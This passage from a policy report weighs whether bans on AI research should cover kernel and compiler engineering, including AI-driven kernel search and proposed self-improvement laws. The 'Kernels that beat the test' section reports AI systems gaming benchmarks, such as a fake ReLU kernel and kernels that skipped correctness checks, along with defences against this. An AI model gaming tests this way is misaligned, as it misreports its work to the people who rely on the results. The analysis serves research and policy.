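| Native double precision only | 64 days | 5.8 years |

Allowing only native FP64 works best on the GB300, but it makes large scientific matrix multiplications 58 times slower. On the B200, the slowdown is smaller, but a violator could finish the run in about two months. Programs that don't rely on large matrix multiplications would slow down little on either chip because emulation doesn't speed them up much now.

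The middle row suggests a compromise in which a chip could accept FP64 inputs, run an approved emulation library and return FP64 outputs, with no other access to its low-precision units. Scientists would keep most of the benefit, while AI training would be roughly 35 to 80 times slower than in FP8. The restriction would have to be very hard to bypass, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls built into chips need two to five more years of development. The restriction would also block iterative refinement in BF16 and many of the specialized AI models for science that the draft encourages.

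Emulation could make it easier for inspectors to check a site's declared work by rerunning it. Świrydowicz and colleagues got bit-for-bit identical results from emulated multiplications on all three GPUs, whereas native FP64 results differed between chips. An inspector could therefore check an emulated multiplication exactly, even on different hardware from the site's.

### How many people a broad rule would reach

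Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups to show that governments could monitor a research ban. The same figures give a rough idea of how many people different rules would affect:

| If the rule covers | Closest group | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the most advanced models | Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| AI research in general | People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
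| Anything that makes AI computing more efficient | Employees of the main AI hardware companies | Up to 1 million |

The last figure is far too high as a count of kernel and compiler engineers because it includes factory workers and sales staff. If between 1% and 10% of these employees write libraries, compilers or other low-level software, that is 10,000 to 100,000 people. The percentages are guesses, and the total leaves out universities, national laboratories and volunteers on open-source projects. A rule that covered all efficiency work would probably apply to tens of thousands of engineers, several times the number who build the most advanced models.

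Academic research would be hard to sort. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems, alongside older conferences on chip design and computer architecture, such as ISCA, ASPLOS and DAC, that now have sessions on AI. Under a broad rule, someone would have to examine papers at all of these conferences. The rule would also affect numerical analysts. The survey by Agullo and colleagues has 40 authors in 13 countries, and only three of the 40 work for chip companies.

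Many more people use this work than produce it. Under a research ban, users could keep their current libraries and compilers, so a weather service could keep forecasting. But old kernels often run poorly on new chips, so the service might buy faster hardware and be unable to get the software that would make the purchase worthwhile.

### Narrower rules

Regulators could limit a rule to certain operations, to work with a stated AI purpose, or to results that someone demonstrates at a large scale. Suppose the list of operations contains attention, expert routing and the training of neural networks in low precision, and that "large scale" means more than 10²² operations:

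| Work | By operation | By stated purpose | By scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attention kernel | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| GEMM kernel for a new chip | Not covered | Depends on what the author says | Not covered |
| General improvement to LLVM | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| FP4 training recipe | Covered | Covered | Covered if tested on a long run |
| Ozaki emulation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
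| BF16 equation solver on Aurora | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A compute threshold is a poor test for kernels because a kernel experiment can take little compute. Świrydowicz and colleagues timed each multiplication 50 times after 10 warm-up runs. At 32,768 rows, those 60 runs take about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, millions of times below the threshold. The threshold would also cover Aurora's solver unless the rule were explicitly limited to AI. It works better for training recipes and parallelism, which need larger trials.

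A purpose test, like the exemption for specialized applications in MIRI's draft, works for software written for a single use, but NVIDIA offers cuBLAS for both AI and science. A company could also fund a GEMM kernel for its language models and accurately describe it as useful for weather forecasting. Regulators could ask which matrix shapes the engineers tuned the kernel for, but a good library covers thousands of shapes.

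A list of operations is the easiest of the three to apply because inspectors can check the code instead of the author's intentions. It would leave a gap for GEMM, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a transformer. The gap would be fairly small on chips whose GEMM kernels already run close to peak speed, but larger on each new generation of chips, when the chipmaker has to write new kernels.

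Supporters of a restriction can reply that much of the most valuable AI kernel work is specific enough to identify. All four versions of FlashAttention compute attention, MegaBlocks handles uneven groups of tokens in mixture-of-experts models, and the kernel for Native Sparse Attention has little use outside that design. NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe is explicitly for pretraining language models. A rule could name these functions without mentioning matrix multiplication or LLVM, and it would not affect most weather scientists or structural engineers.

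Such a rule would still affect scientists who use neural networks. Models that predict protein structures or the weather often contain attention, and the draft is supposed to leave this kind of specialized AI alone. Some of these models use distinctive kernels, such as AlphaFold 2's, which adds a term for each pair of amino acids to the attention scores. But a faster kernel for ordinary attention would help both protein models and chatbots, so if biologists were exempt and developed one, anyone could use it unless they kept the code secret.

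## AI systems that optimize kernels and compilers

All the rules discussed so far assume that a person does the engineering. Since 2025, AI systems have also written many kernels, and Google has used one of these kernels to train its own models. A ban on research now has to account for engineering that a company can largely leave to software.

Kernel work suits AI because software can check the results. Every new kernel must match the output of a reference program, a timer measures its run time in milliseconds, and a failed attempt wastes only a little chip time. Learning methods are harder to search for because a method that looks good in a small training run may fail in a large one.

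### The search loop

Most of these systems repeat the same cycle:

1. A language model reads the current program and its scores, then proposes a change.
2. A compiler turns the new program into instructions for the chip.
3. The evaluator, a separate program, runs the kernel on test inputs and compares its outputs with the reference.
4. If the outputs match, the evaluator times the kernel.
5. The system keeps the best programs and starts the next round from them.

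In *AutoKernel* (2026), an agent edits a single file, and a benchmark runs five correctness checks on the result. The system then keeps the change, reverts it, or moves on to another kernel.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a database of programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a way of computing on encrypted data, explains that AlphaEvolve balances speed against variety. It may keep a slower program because its length or complexity differs from the others, which helps when small changes to the fastest program no longer improve it. A person writes the instructions, a starting program and the evaluator, and AlphaEvolve can then run by itself.

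### A 23% gain that saved 1%

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made an important kernel in Google's Gemini models 23% faster. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The saving is so much smaller because the rest of the run takes as long as before. If a kernel takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then:

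new time / old time = (1 − p) + p / s

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of Gemini's training time, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

| Kernel's share of the run | Time saved if it runs 1.23 times as fast | 3 times | 399 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
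| 30% | 5.6% | 20% | 29.9% |
| 90% | 16.8% | 60% | 89.8% |

Google DeepMind picked an important kernel. Alexander Novikov, one of its researchers, says in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up will have as much impact as possible.

A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million, and twenty such improvements would cut the running time by 18%. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time engineers need to optimize a kernel from weeks to days, which may matter more in the long run than any single result. But faster searching doesn't raise the limit on hardware utilization, so automation may bring the available savings sooner without making them larger.

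The same system did several other kinds of work that a research ban might treat differently. It made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's forthcoming AI chips. It also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice.

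### KernelBench and the choice of baseline

*KernelBench* (2025) became the standard test of whether language models can write fast kernels. In each of its 250 main tasks, a language model is given a PyTorch program and must write a faster one with the same outputs. The programs consist of 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. The main score, fast₁, is the share of tasks on which the new program is both correct and faster than PyTorch. In early 2025, language models given one attempt per task scored below 20% on average.

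The models did much better with feedback. On the short sequences, the score of DeepSeek's R1 rose from 36% to 72% after ten rounds of revision, according to the summary of KernelBench in *AutoSci* (2026).

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) gave the models even more help. METR removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent made up to 300 attempts at each problem, eight at a time, and often started from an earlier success. With OpenAI's small model o3-mini, the average speed-up was 1.81 times. Taking the best result from any model raised the average to 2.01, compared with 1.05 for the original KernelBench agents.

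METR spent up to $35 per agent on the search, while a human expert can cost thousands of dollars per kernel. METR estimates that optimizing a program this way pays for itself if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on an H100. At 1.81 times the speed, a 27-hour job takes about 15 hours, and the 12 hours of GPU time saved cover the cost of the search.

METR warned against concluding that AI could replace kernel engineers. The tasks started from simple PyTorch code, used one GPU, and covered only inference. METR estimated that leading companies spend about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model. Its agents failed to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints.

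*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later produced a much lower number. It tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 1.43 under the usual rules but 0.88 under stricter ones, so under the stricter rules its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

Most of the drop came from a fairer baseline. NVIDIA's recent chips have a mode called TF32, which rounds 32-bit numbers to fewer bits before multiplying them and can be up to eight times as fast. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench had left it off, so a generated program could score well just by calling NVIDIA's matrix library in this mode. On the short sequences, turning TF32 on for PyTorch cut GPT-5.5's score from 1.67 to 0.88, which means much of the original score came from the change of number format rather than skill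 at writing kernels. Tougher correctness tests cut the score further, to 0.85.

The two averages treat failures differently, so the 0.88 doesn't show that models got worse after METR's study. When a model fails to beat the original program, METR counts the speed-up as 1, since a user would keep the old code. Zhang and colleagues include slower kernels at their actual speed. If a model makes one program twice as fast and another 0.4 times as fast, the geometric mean is 0.89 by their method and 1.41 by METR's. METR's average is closer to what a company would save, while the Zhang average is a better test of how reliably a model writes fast code. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model only five independent attempts, with no feedback.

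### Kernels that beat the test

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that it said could make common operations run 10 to 100 times as fast as they do in PyTorch. (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs.) Within days, outside programmers found that some of the most impressive kernels didn't work. One with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana published a more robust way of testing kernels later that year.

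METR found a similar flaw in one of its own results that month. The test first computed the correct answer with the reference program. METR believes that when the new kernel requested memory for its output, it received the block that still held this answer, so it could pass without calculating anything.

GPT-5.5 found a simpler shortcut for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. KernelBench's random test inputs were never negative. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned any input of the test's size unchanged, for a reported speed-up of 374 times.

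Later benchmarks guard against these tricks in several ways:

- Zhang and colleagues repeat each correctness test with the inputs tripled, divided by 100, and multiplied by −1. The last of these exposes the false ReLU.
- METR removed tasks whose outputs hardly depend on the inputs. One asked for the average of a softmax's outputs, which always sum to 1, so with four outputs the answer is always 0.25. Returning 0.25 is correct, but it doesn't test kernel writing.
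- METR also discarded 17 solutions that ran work in separate streams on the GPU, because its timer couldn't measure them reliably.
- Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* uses larger inputs, which lengthen the ReLU task from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. Fixed overheads then distort the timing much less.
- Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026) describes 100 tasks in which a fast time isn't enough, because the agent must also produce a genuine Triton kernel.

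These problems would matter to a regulator who judged research by the size of its gains. Under a rule against "dramatic" improvements, a worthless ReLU kernel would look far more dangerous than FlashAttention. Weak tests also make it harder to know whether a kernel still computes the same function. METR accepted any output within 0.01 of the reference, and notes that companies also check how a kernel affects the finished model and the stability of training.

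### Company systems and the 2026 models

In February 2025, NVIDIA's Chen, Xu and Devleker described an early industrial system pairing DeepSeek-R1 with a program that checked each kernel and sent back corrections. The system wrote correct kernels for all of KernelBench's single operations and 96% of its short sequences of operations, but these figures don't measure how fast the kernels ran.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a Meta system that writes kernels for several kinds of AI chip. In one case study, the system merged a matrix multiplication with the adjacent normalization step, and the merged kernel ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on Meta's production workloads. A human expert might have thought of merging them, but finding tile sizes that work for every input size takes a lot of trial and error. Meta says the system cut development time from weeks to hours.

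By November 2026, agents could also build the kind of kernel that METR's agents had failed to build. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes KernelSeek, which wrote forward-pass FlashAttention kernels for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips without using NVIDIA's libraries. The Blackwell version has about 10,200 lines. Several of the most important gains came from changes outside the kernels, such as removing a data copy that took about 38 microseconds per call. KernelSeek's developers tested it on many input sizes, because kernels tuned for only a few often lose part of their advantage in real use.

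AI companies also test kernel writing when they assess whether a new model could automate AI research. Anthropic includes such a task in the system cards for its Claude models. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists best speed-ups of 399 times for that model, 190 for Opus 4.6 and 252 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 did better than the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because a score based on the best result depends partly on luck.

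A 399-fold speedup is possible only if the original program is very slow. If the faster version performs the same operations, the original used at most 0.25% of the chip's peak speed. No AI company would train a large model with code that slow, so the result doesn't mean Claude could cut a training bill 399-fold. Mythos Preview did beat the best human results on all the automated research tasks in the set, which made the set useless for measuring further progress. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model couldn't yet replace its research staff, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

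The later Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small model by a factor of 69.61, according to Data Science Dojo. A speedup measured on a whole training program can come from better learning methods as well as faster kernels, so this figure may combine gains in F with gains in utilization.

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *KernelBench*, 2025 | PyTorch | Faster on under 20% of tasks |
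| METR, 2025 | PyTorch, keeping the old code after a failure | 1.81 times as fast with o3-mini |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | The kernel Google was using for Gemini | 1.23 times as fast |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A very slow starting program | Up to 399 times as fast |
| *KernelBench-Verified*, July 2026 | PyTorch with TF32 | 0.88 times as fast for GPT-5.5 |

Of these, only AlphaEvolve's result is a gain over code that a leading company was already using to train its models.

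### A training cap doesn't stop an existing model

When an AI system writes a kernel, it is doing inference, which means running a finished model. A cap on training doesn't restrict inference.

A cap on inference would also have to be very low to stop a kernel search. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If it processes 10,000 tokens in each of 300 attempts, it performs 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, not counting those needed to test the kernels. The smallest training run that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would monitor is more than 16,000 times larger. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could perform the model's operations in about six minutes at 10% utilization.

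Scher and colleagues write that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, because better algorithms could make up for restrictions on hardware. Their draft agreement focuses on training, and they say that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They hope to have the agreement in place before anyone builds such an AI.

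Inspectors can tell whether a data centre is training a new model without reading what existing models write. To find a kernel search, they would need to examine the prompts or outputs, which may be confidential. They would also have to decide what a kernel was for, since a request to speed up matrix multiplication could come from a weather service rather than an AI developer.

Companies that run models for customers can impose some limits on their use. Data Science Dojo reports that when users ask Claude Fable 5 for help with developing frontier language models, Anthropic passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic revised this safeguard two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the card's changelog. Such filters work only on models that stay on the company's computers, because anyone can run a model with downloadable weights without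 one.

### Who conducted the research?

The draft agreement bans some research outright, but an automated search may produce a better kernel that nobody has read or understood. Whether such a search counts as "research" depends partly on wording. Compilers have long generated and timed many versions of a kernel, and few people would call each run research. A language model can make much larger changes, but the engineer may still only start the program and take the fastest result.

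Someone who asks an AI system for a faster training kernel seems fairly clearly responsible for the work, because she chose the goal, wrote the evaluator and supplied the chips. A chemist is likewise responsible for an experiment that a laboratory robot performs. It would be strange if otherwise illegal work became legal because she didn't look at the resulting kernel.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the goal is broad. A manager might tell an agent to "reduce our computing costs", and it might rewrite a kernel, turn off idle machines, or find a better learning method. The manager never asked for AI research, so he may have broken no rule if the law requires intent, even if the agent made a major discovery. Without that requirement, he could be liable for something he had no reason to expect. The company that provides the search could also be held responsible. Google has offered AlphaEvolve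 through Google Cloud, so the person who sets the goal may be only a customer of the company that runs the models.

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by looking at the evaluator, which is often much shorter than the kernels. If the evaluator requires the same outputs as the reference and measures time, the search can find faster ways to compute the function, but it shouldn't be able to find a better learning method. If the evaluator instead trains a small model with a fixed number of operations and measures the loss, the search is for ways to reduce F. An engineer can turn one kind of search into the other by replacing the evaluator.

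This test can fail. The ReLU kernel passed an evaluator that was supposed to reject it, and a dishonest company could show inspectors the wrong evaluator. But a regulator who wanted to allow faster kernels while banning better learning methods would have something definite to inspect.

Automation also weakens the draft's main way of detecting banned research. Scher and colleagues expect governments to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. With a good agent, someone without those skills could produce a useful kernel and wouldn't need colleagues who might report the work. However, if the law requires it, companies can keep a record of every program an automated search tries.

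The draft's whitelist for monitored training runs would still partly work, because inspectors check the training code regardless of who or what wrote it. But they would need help reviewing a 10,200-line kernel, possibly from an AI system.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans in September 2026 for a bill to ban AI models that "recursively self-improve". *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), relying on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, reports that the ban would also cover models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

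Whether a model improves itself by speeding up its successor's training depends on what "self" means. If it means one set of parameters, the model hasn't improved itself, since its parameters stay the same. If it means a company's series of models, each of which helps to build the next, the kernel's 1% saving in training time might already have been an early step in recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve helped with "training the large language models underlying AlphaEvolve itself".

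"Recursively" implies a loop, so a single kernel may not qualify. A company that asks each new model to optimize the training of the next one has such a loop. The gains from kernels alone would shrink as utilization approached its limit, but the summary sets no minimum gain.

The ban could also apply either to models that do this or to any model that can. Under the second reading, it might cover any model that writes good kernels, even if nobody uses it for training. Khanna's proposed agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, so it might be able to settle these questions through licence conditions.

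### The Whitesides and Harrigan monitoring bill

In August 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026). Rather than banning anything, the bill concerns the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tests frontier models before release.

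Under the bill, the agency could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI "to facilitate or conduct research on or development of" the model being tested. The disclosure could include measures the company already keeps, an estimate of how much the AI was used "without human review", and the method behind that estimate. The agency would also have to test how well the new model could itself do AI research. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides says the aim is to understand "who is actually training and improving these models".

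Despite the bill's title, its operative text never uses the term "self-improving". It applies to help from any AI system, so nobody has to decide whether a model and its successor are the same "self". An AI-written training kernel almost certainly facilitates the development of the model it helps train, even if it leaves learning unchanged.

| What happens | Khanna's ban, from the summary | Whitesides and Harrigan's bill |
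|---|---|---|
| A model writes a kernel that makes its own answers faster | Unclear, since the model is faster but not more capable | Disclosed only if the kernel also helps to develop a frontier model |
| A model writes a kernel for its successor's training, and an engineer reads it | Covered only if "self" includes successors | Disclosed on request |
| Nobody reads the same kernel | The same, but a stronger case for covering it | Disclosed on request and included in the estimate of unreviewed use |
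| An ordinary compiler tunes the kernel | Not covered | Depends on whether the compiler counts as an AI system |

"Human review" is hard to measure in a kernel search. If an agent tries 300 kernels and an engineer reads only the winning one, she has reviewed less than 1% of the agent's work but all the code that the company uses. If she only checks that the winning kernel passes its tests, companies might disagree about whether that counts as review. The bill lets each developer choose how to measure it, so companies are hard to compare.

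A developer may also not know how much AI contributed. If NVIDIA used AI to write part of its matrix library, every company that trained models with it would benefit. The bill's wording could cover this, but the developer would have to learn from NVIDIA that AI was used.

### California's proposed limit on computing power

In December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, and a state office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The limits would cover computing power used for inference, which a cap on training would not.

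However, the computing power used in a kernel search is a poor measure of its effect. The 300 attempts in the earlier example would use a negligible share of a large company's capacity, yet the result could speed up every later training run. A search for learning methods uses much more computing power, because the evaluator has to train a model to test each idea. The California limit would therefore restrict automated work on learning methods more than on kernels. Faster kernels would also let a company run more of those training experiments on the same share of its chips.

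## Arguments for and against including systems engineering in a research restriction

The main published arguments about banning AI research concern better learning methods and contain little about kernels, compilers or number formats. A lawmaker deciding whether to restrict this engineering must therefore extend arguments that were made about learning methods.

### Who has argued for and against a research ban

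Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary because algorithms improve steadily and occasionally leap ahead. They add that an approach other than deep learning might succeed with far less computing power, in which case a training cap would give little protection. Systems engineering mostly contributes to the steady improvement and rarely produces a leap, and a kernel written for transformers wouldn't help someone using an entirely different approach.

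*Why a research ban?*, a page for general readers on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to be more onerous and would fail sooner. It calls better algorithms and better hardware "two horses drawing the same cart off a cliff". It also guesses that a law against publishing clever new algorithms would deter about 99.9% of people. By this reasoning, software that gets more out of the same hardware presumably adds to the danger too.

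In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the option of restraining AI later. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring. He expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research, but does not specify their scope. Nobody can withdraw a published kernel either, though it loses value as chips change.

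Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports restraining AI development when safety requires it, but doubts that governments could enforce limits on research in other countries. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues that a country might spot a rival's new data centres but would struggle to rule out a secret research team. He thinks the surveillance needed to be confident would be "extremely scary in itself". He puts more hope in limits on computing power that tighten as algorithms improve, and thinks they could work for at least a few years.

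The newsletter essay *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* opposes all restrictions on software and favors neutral hardware limits. It mentions kernels only to say that writing faster ones is software work, not a change of algorithm like the move to transformers. It describes bans on publishing either kind of work as legally and politically unrealistic.

None of these authors argues specifically for or against covering kernels. The two arguments below apply their reasoning to systems engineering, and no one named here has endorsed either argument in this form.

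### The argument for including it

1. A research restriction exists to keep dangerous AI out of reach.
2. Whether an AI is within reach depends on how much its training costs and how long it takes.
3. Systems engineering lowers both.
4. Restricted research should therefore include systems engineering.

Most supporters of a restriction would accept this account of its purpose. But cheaper electricity also makes AI more attainable, and MIRI's draft agreement doesn't restrict power stations. The argument therefore also needs the premise that restricting this engineering would prevent enough harm to justify the drawbacks.

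Cost and time matter least to a developer who obeys an operation cap. At $2 per chip-hour, a run at a cap of 10²⁴ operations on H100s using 8-bit numbers costs about $700,000 at 40% utilization and $470,000 at 60%. A large company could easily afford either, and the cap rules out a larger run in both cases.

The company could use the compute it saves to experiment with learning methods, so faster kernels might indirectly lower F, the number of operations needed. But many of these experiments already need little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Faster kernels would help more with the larger tests that show whether an idea still works at scale. A research ban would already cover both kinds of experiment, so this effect matters only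 where people evade the ban.

Cost and time matter much more on unmonitored hardware. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would take about 30 months to perform 10²⁴ 8-bit operations at 40% utilization, and about 20 months at 60%. Such a run would be illegal either way, but at 60% the violators would have to keep it secret for about ten fewer months.

A government that refuses to join the agreement has no legal cap and may be limited mainly by the chips it can buy or smuggle. If it has 10,000 H100s, raising utilization from 40% to 60% would add as much computing power as smuggling in another 5,000.

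Kernels written during a halt would also matter if the halt ended suddenly. Suppose a country leaves the agreement and starts a run of 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 H100s. Better utilization from those kernels would cut the training time from 146 days to 97, leaving other governments seven weeks less to respond.

These examples assume that the kernels suit the violator's chips, which may not be true. A project with smuggled H100s gains little from a kernel written for Rubin. If an agreement also stopped the design of better AI chips, as MIRI's would, engineers would eventually have little left to gain from tuning software for the final generation.

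The argument therefore supports restricting engineering that helps people the cap doesn't reach, but it gives little reason to stop a law-abiding company from saving money on a permitted run.

### The argument for leaving it out

1. The gains from systems engineering are bounded.
2. The work doesn't change what a model learns.
3. It has many uses outside AI.
4. It is hard to police.
5. A research restriction should therefore leave it out.

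The remaining gain on a given chip is probably about a factor of 4. If F falls threefold a year, that equals about 15 months of progress in learning methods. It would equal far more under a successful ban. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of its old pace, F would take more than 12 years to fall by a factor of 4, and anyone who could get the same factor from systems engineering that was still legal would have a large advantage.

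The ceiling on utilization also doesn't account for work that makes very large runs possible. Such work could help a government outside the agreement, though not a small hidden cluster. Even so, a known ceiling lets regulators set hardware limits that assume the best possible software, which they can't do for learning methods.

One argument for exempting systems engineering is that it leaves learning unchanged. This is a good reason not to call it algorithmic progress in the narrow sense, but a weaker reason to allow it, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous whether its developer reduced the number of operations or the price of each one. The claim is also false when engineers design an architecture and its kernel together, as with Native Sparse Attention. A regulator could ban the new architecture without mentioning its kernel, but this wouldn't cover a method published before the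 ban that everyone ignored because it ran too slowly. A new kernel could make that method practical, and F would fall in practice without any new research on learning.

A ban on systems engineering research would also hold back work outside AI, but this objection isn't decisive. MIRI's draft restricts the design of better AI chips, even though chip design also has wide uses. The objection is weak for attention kernels, but supporters of including systems engineering have no good answer to it for matrix multiplication or general compilers.

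Research on learning methods is hard to police too. Scher says a cluster of 8 H100-equivalents is small enough to be "effectively undetectable". If difficulty of detection were reason enough to exempt kernels, it would also be reason to exempt much of the research the ban is meant to stop. A law can also deter people who would probably never be caught, because most companies and researchers want to obey it.

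Kernels are still harder to police because testing them takes so little computing power. Automated optimization adds to the difficulty, which is a reason to worry more about kernels but also to expect less from banning them. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, and suggests software that checks models' inputs and outputs for restricted research. But the software would work only on monitored chips, and a kernel search needs very few chips.

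Much of the disagreement depends on how well governments can control hardware. If they can find small clusters and lower the limit on them, they can offset better kernels without restricting engineers. Otherwise, banning kernel research would delay violators somewhat, but the same clusters would still benefit from any better learning method that leaked.

### Designs between a ban and an exemption

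Governments could require engineers to report their work without banning it, much as MIRI's draft would treat "Controlled" research. Scher describes two ways to do this. Researchers could register their plans in advance, or submit results for review before publication. Companies would have to register each automated search rather than each kernel, since one search can produce hundreds of kernels. Monitoring also needs a regulator who can act on the information, for example by lowering a hardware limit. Confidentiality would be difficult to maintain in an international body. Carlsmith warns that countries would expect their rivals' staff to pass on any secrets they saw there, so a reporting rule could spread the kernels it was meant to track.

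A restriction could instead apply only to improvements above a stated gain, such as a 1.3-fold reduction in chip-hours. This would exempt routine work, but the law would have to specify the chip, training task and baseline program used to measure the gain, and count related improvements together. Engineers usually don't know how large a gain will be until they test the kernel, so the rule would work better as a limit on using or releasing kernels than on writing them.

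Another option is to restrict a list of AI-specific kernels and exempt general libraries. Regulators would have to update the list as architectures changed, and compilers could undermine the restriction. If an exempt general compiler could automatically find rewrites like FlashAttention's, all its users would get a fast attention kernel without an engineer having to write one.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes limiting the publication of "training algorithms / runtime improvements". "Runtime improvements" could cover kernels, though the group's main examples are the transformer and decentralized training. A publication rule would have to cover compiled programs as well as source code and papers, because a user can run a fast library without seeing how it works. Companies could still make savings with their own kernels, so the rule would only slow the spread of those savings. It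 would also do little against someone whose AI agent could rediscover the kernel.

Publication limits also raise constitutional problems in the United States. In Bernstein v. United States (1996), a federal district court treated source code as speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2025, MIRI published a paper on the litigation risks of classifying AI research. Supporters of a restriction can cite older precedents for secrecy, including the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapons designs by default.

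Finally, governments could leave systems engineering unrestricted and tighten hardware limits as it improves. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, comes close to this. It defines "algorithmic improvement" broadly enough to include savings in time or cost, but instead of banning research, it would have members review the cap at least once a year. However, the draft caps only operations, at 10²⁴, so it would also need a limit on unmonitored chips to respond to faster kernels.

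A hardware limit could also apply to memory. Barnett suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters as a response to distributed training. Faster arithmetic wouldn't weaken this limit, but smaller number formats and memory-saving kernels such as FlashAttention would.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulating how companies divide their computing power. In one version, a company would have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers. A kernel that made training 1.5 times as fast would let the remaining 30% do as much training as 45% did before. The government would have to raise the minimum to 80% to cancel the gain. The group also suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow automated kernel searches but would not restrict human engineers.

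### A kernel that raises utilization from 40% to 60%

Suppose an engineer writes an attention kernel for the H100 and wants to publish it. In her company's training runs, which use long inputs, attention takes half the time. Her kernel makes attention three times as fast without changing the function it computes, so the whole run takes two-thirds as long and GPU utilization rises from 40% to 60%.

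The table shows what would happen under each rule. The last column gives the time a secret project would need to perform 10²⁴ operations with 8-bit numbers on the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, assuming the project has no other source of faster kernels.

| Rule | What the engineer may do | Her company's permitted run | Secret project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Write and publish the kernel | Saves a third of its chip-hours | 20 months |
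| Ban on all efficiency research | Neither write nor publish it | No saving | 30 months |
| Monitoring without a ban | Write and publish it after reporting it | Saves a third | 20 months, but the regulator knows |
| Ban on gains above 1.3-fold | Neither use nor publish it | No saving | 30 months |
| Ban on AI-specific kernels | Neither write nor publish it | No saving | 30 months |
| Limits on publication | Write it and use it at work | Saves a third | 30 months |
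| Free work, tighter hardware limit | Write and publish it | Saves a third | 32 months, on 10 chips instead of 16 |

The ban on gains above 1.3-fold gives this result only if the regulator measures the company's whole run with long inputs, where the gain is 1.5. On the attention step alone, the gain is 3. In a run with shorter inputs, where attention takes 15% of the time, the gain is 1.11, so the kernel would be legal.

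A ban on AI-specific kernels would stop an engineer who saves time by writing one, but not a colleague who saves just as much time with a better matrix-multiplication library. Secret projects could use that library too.

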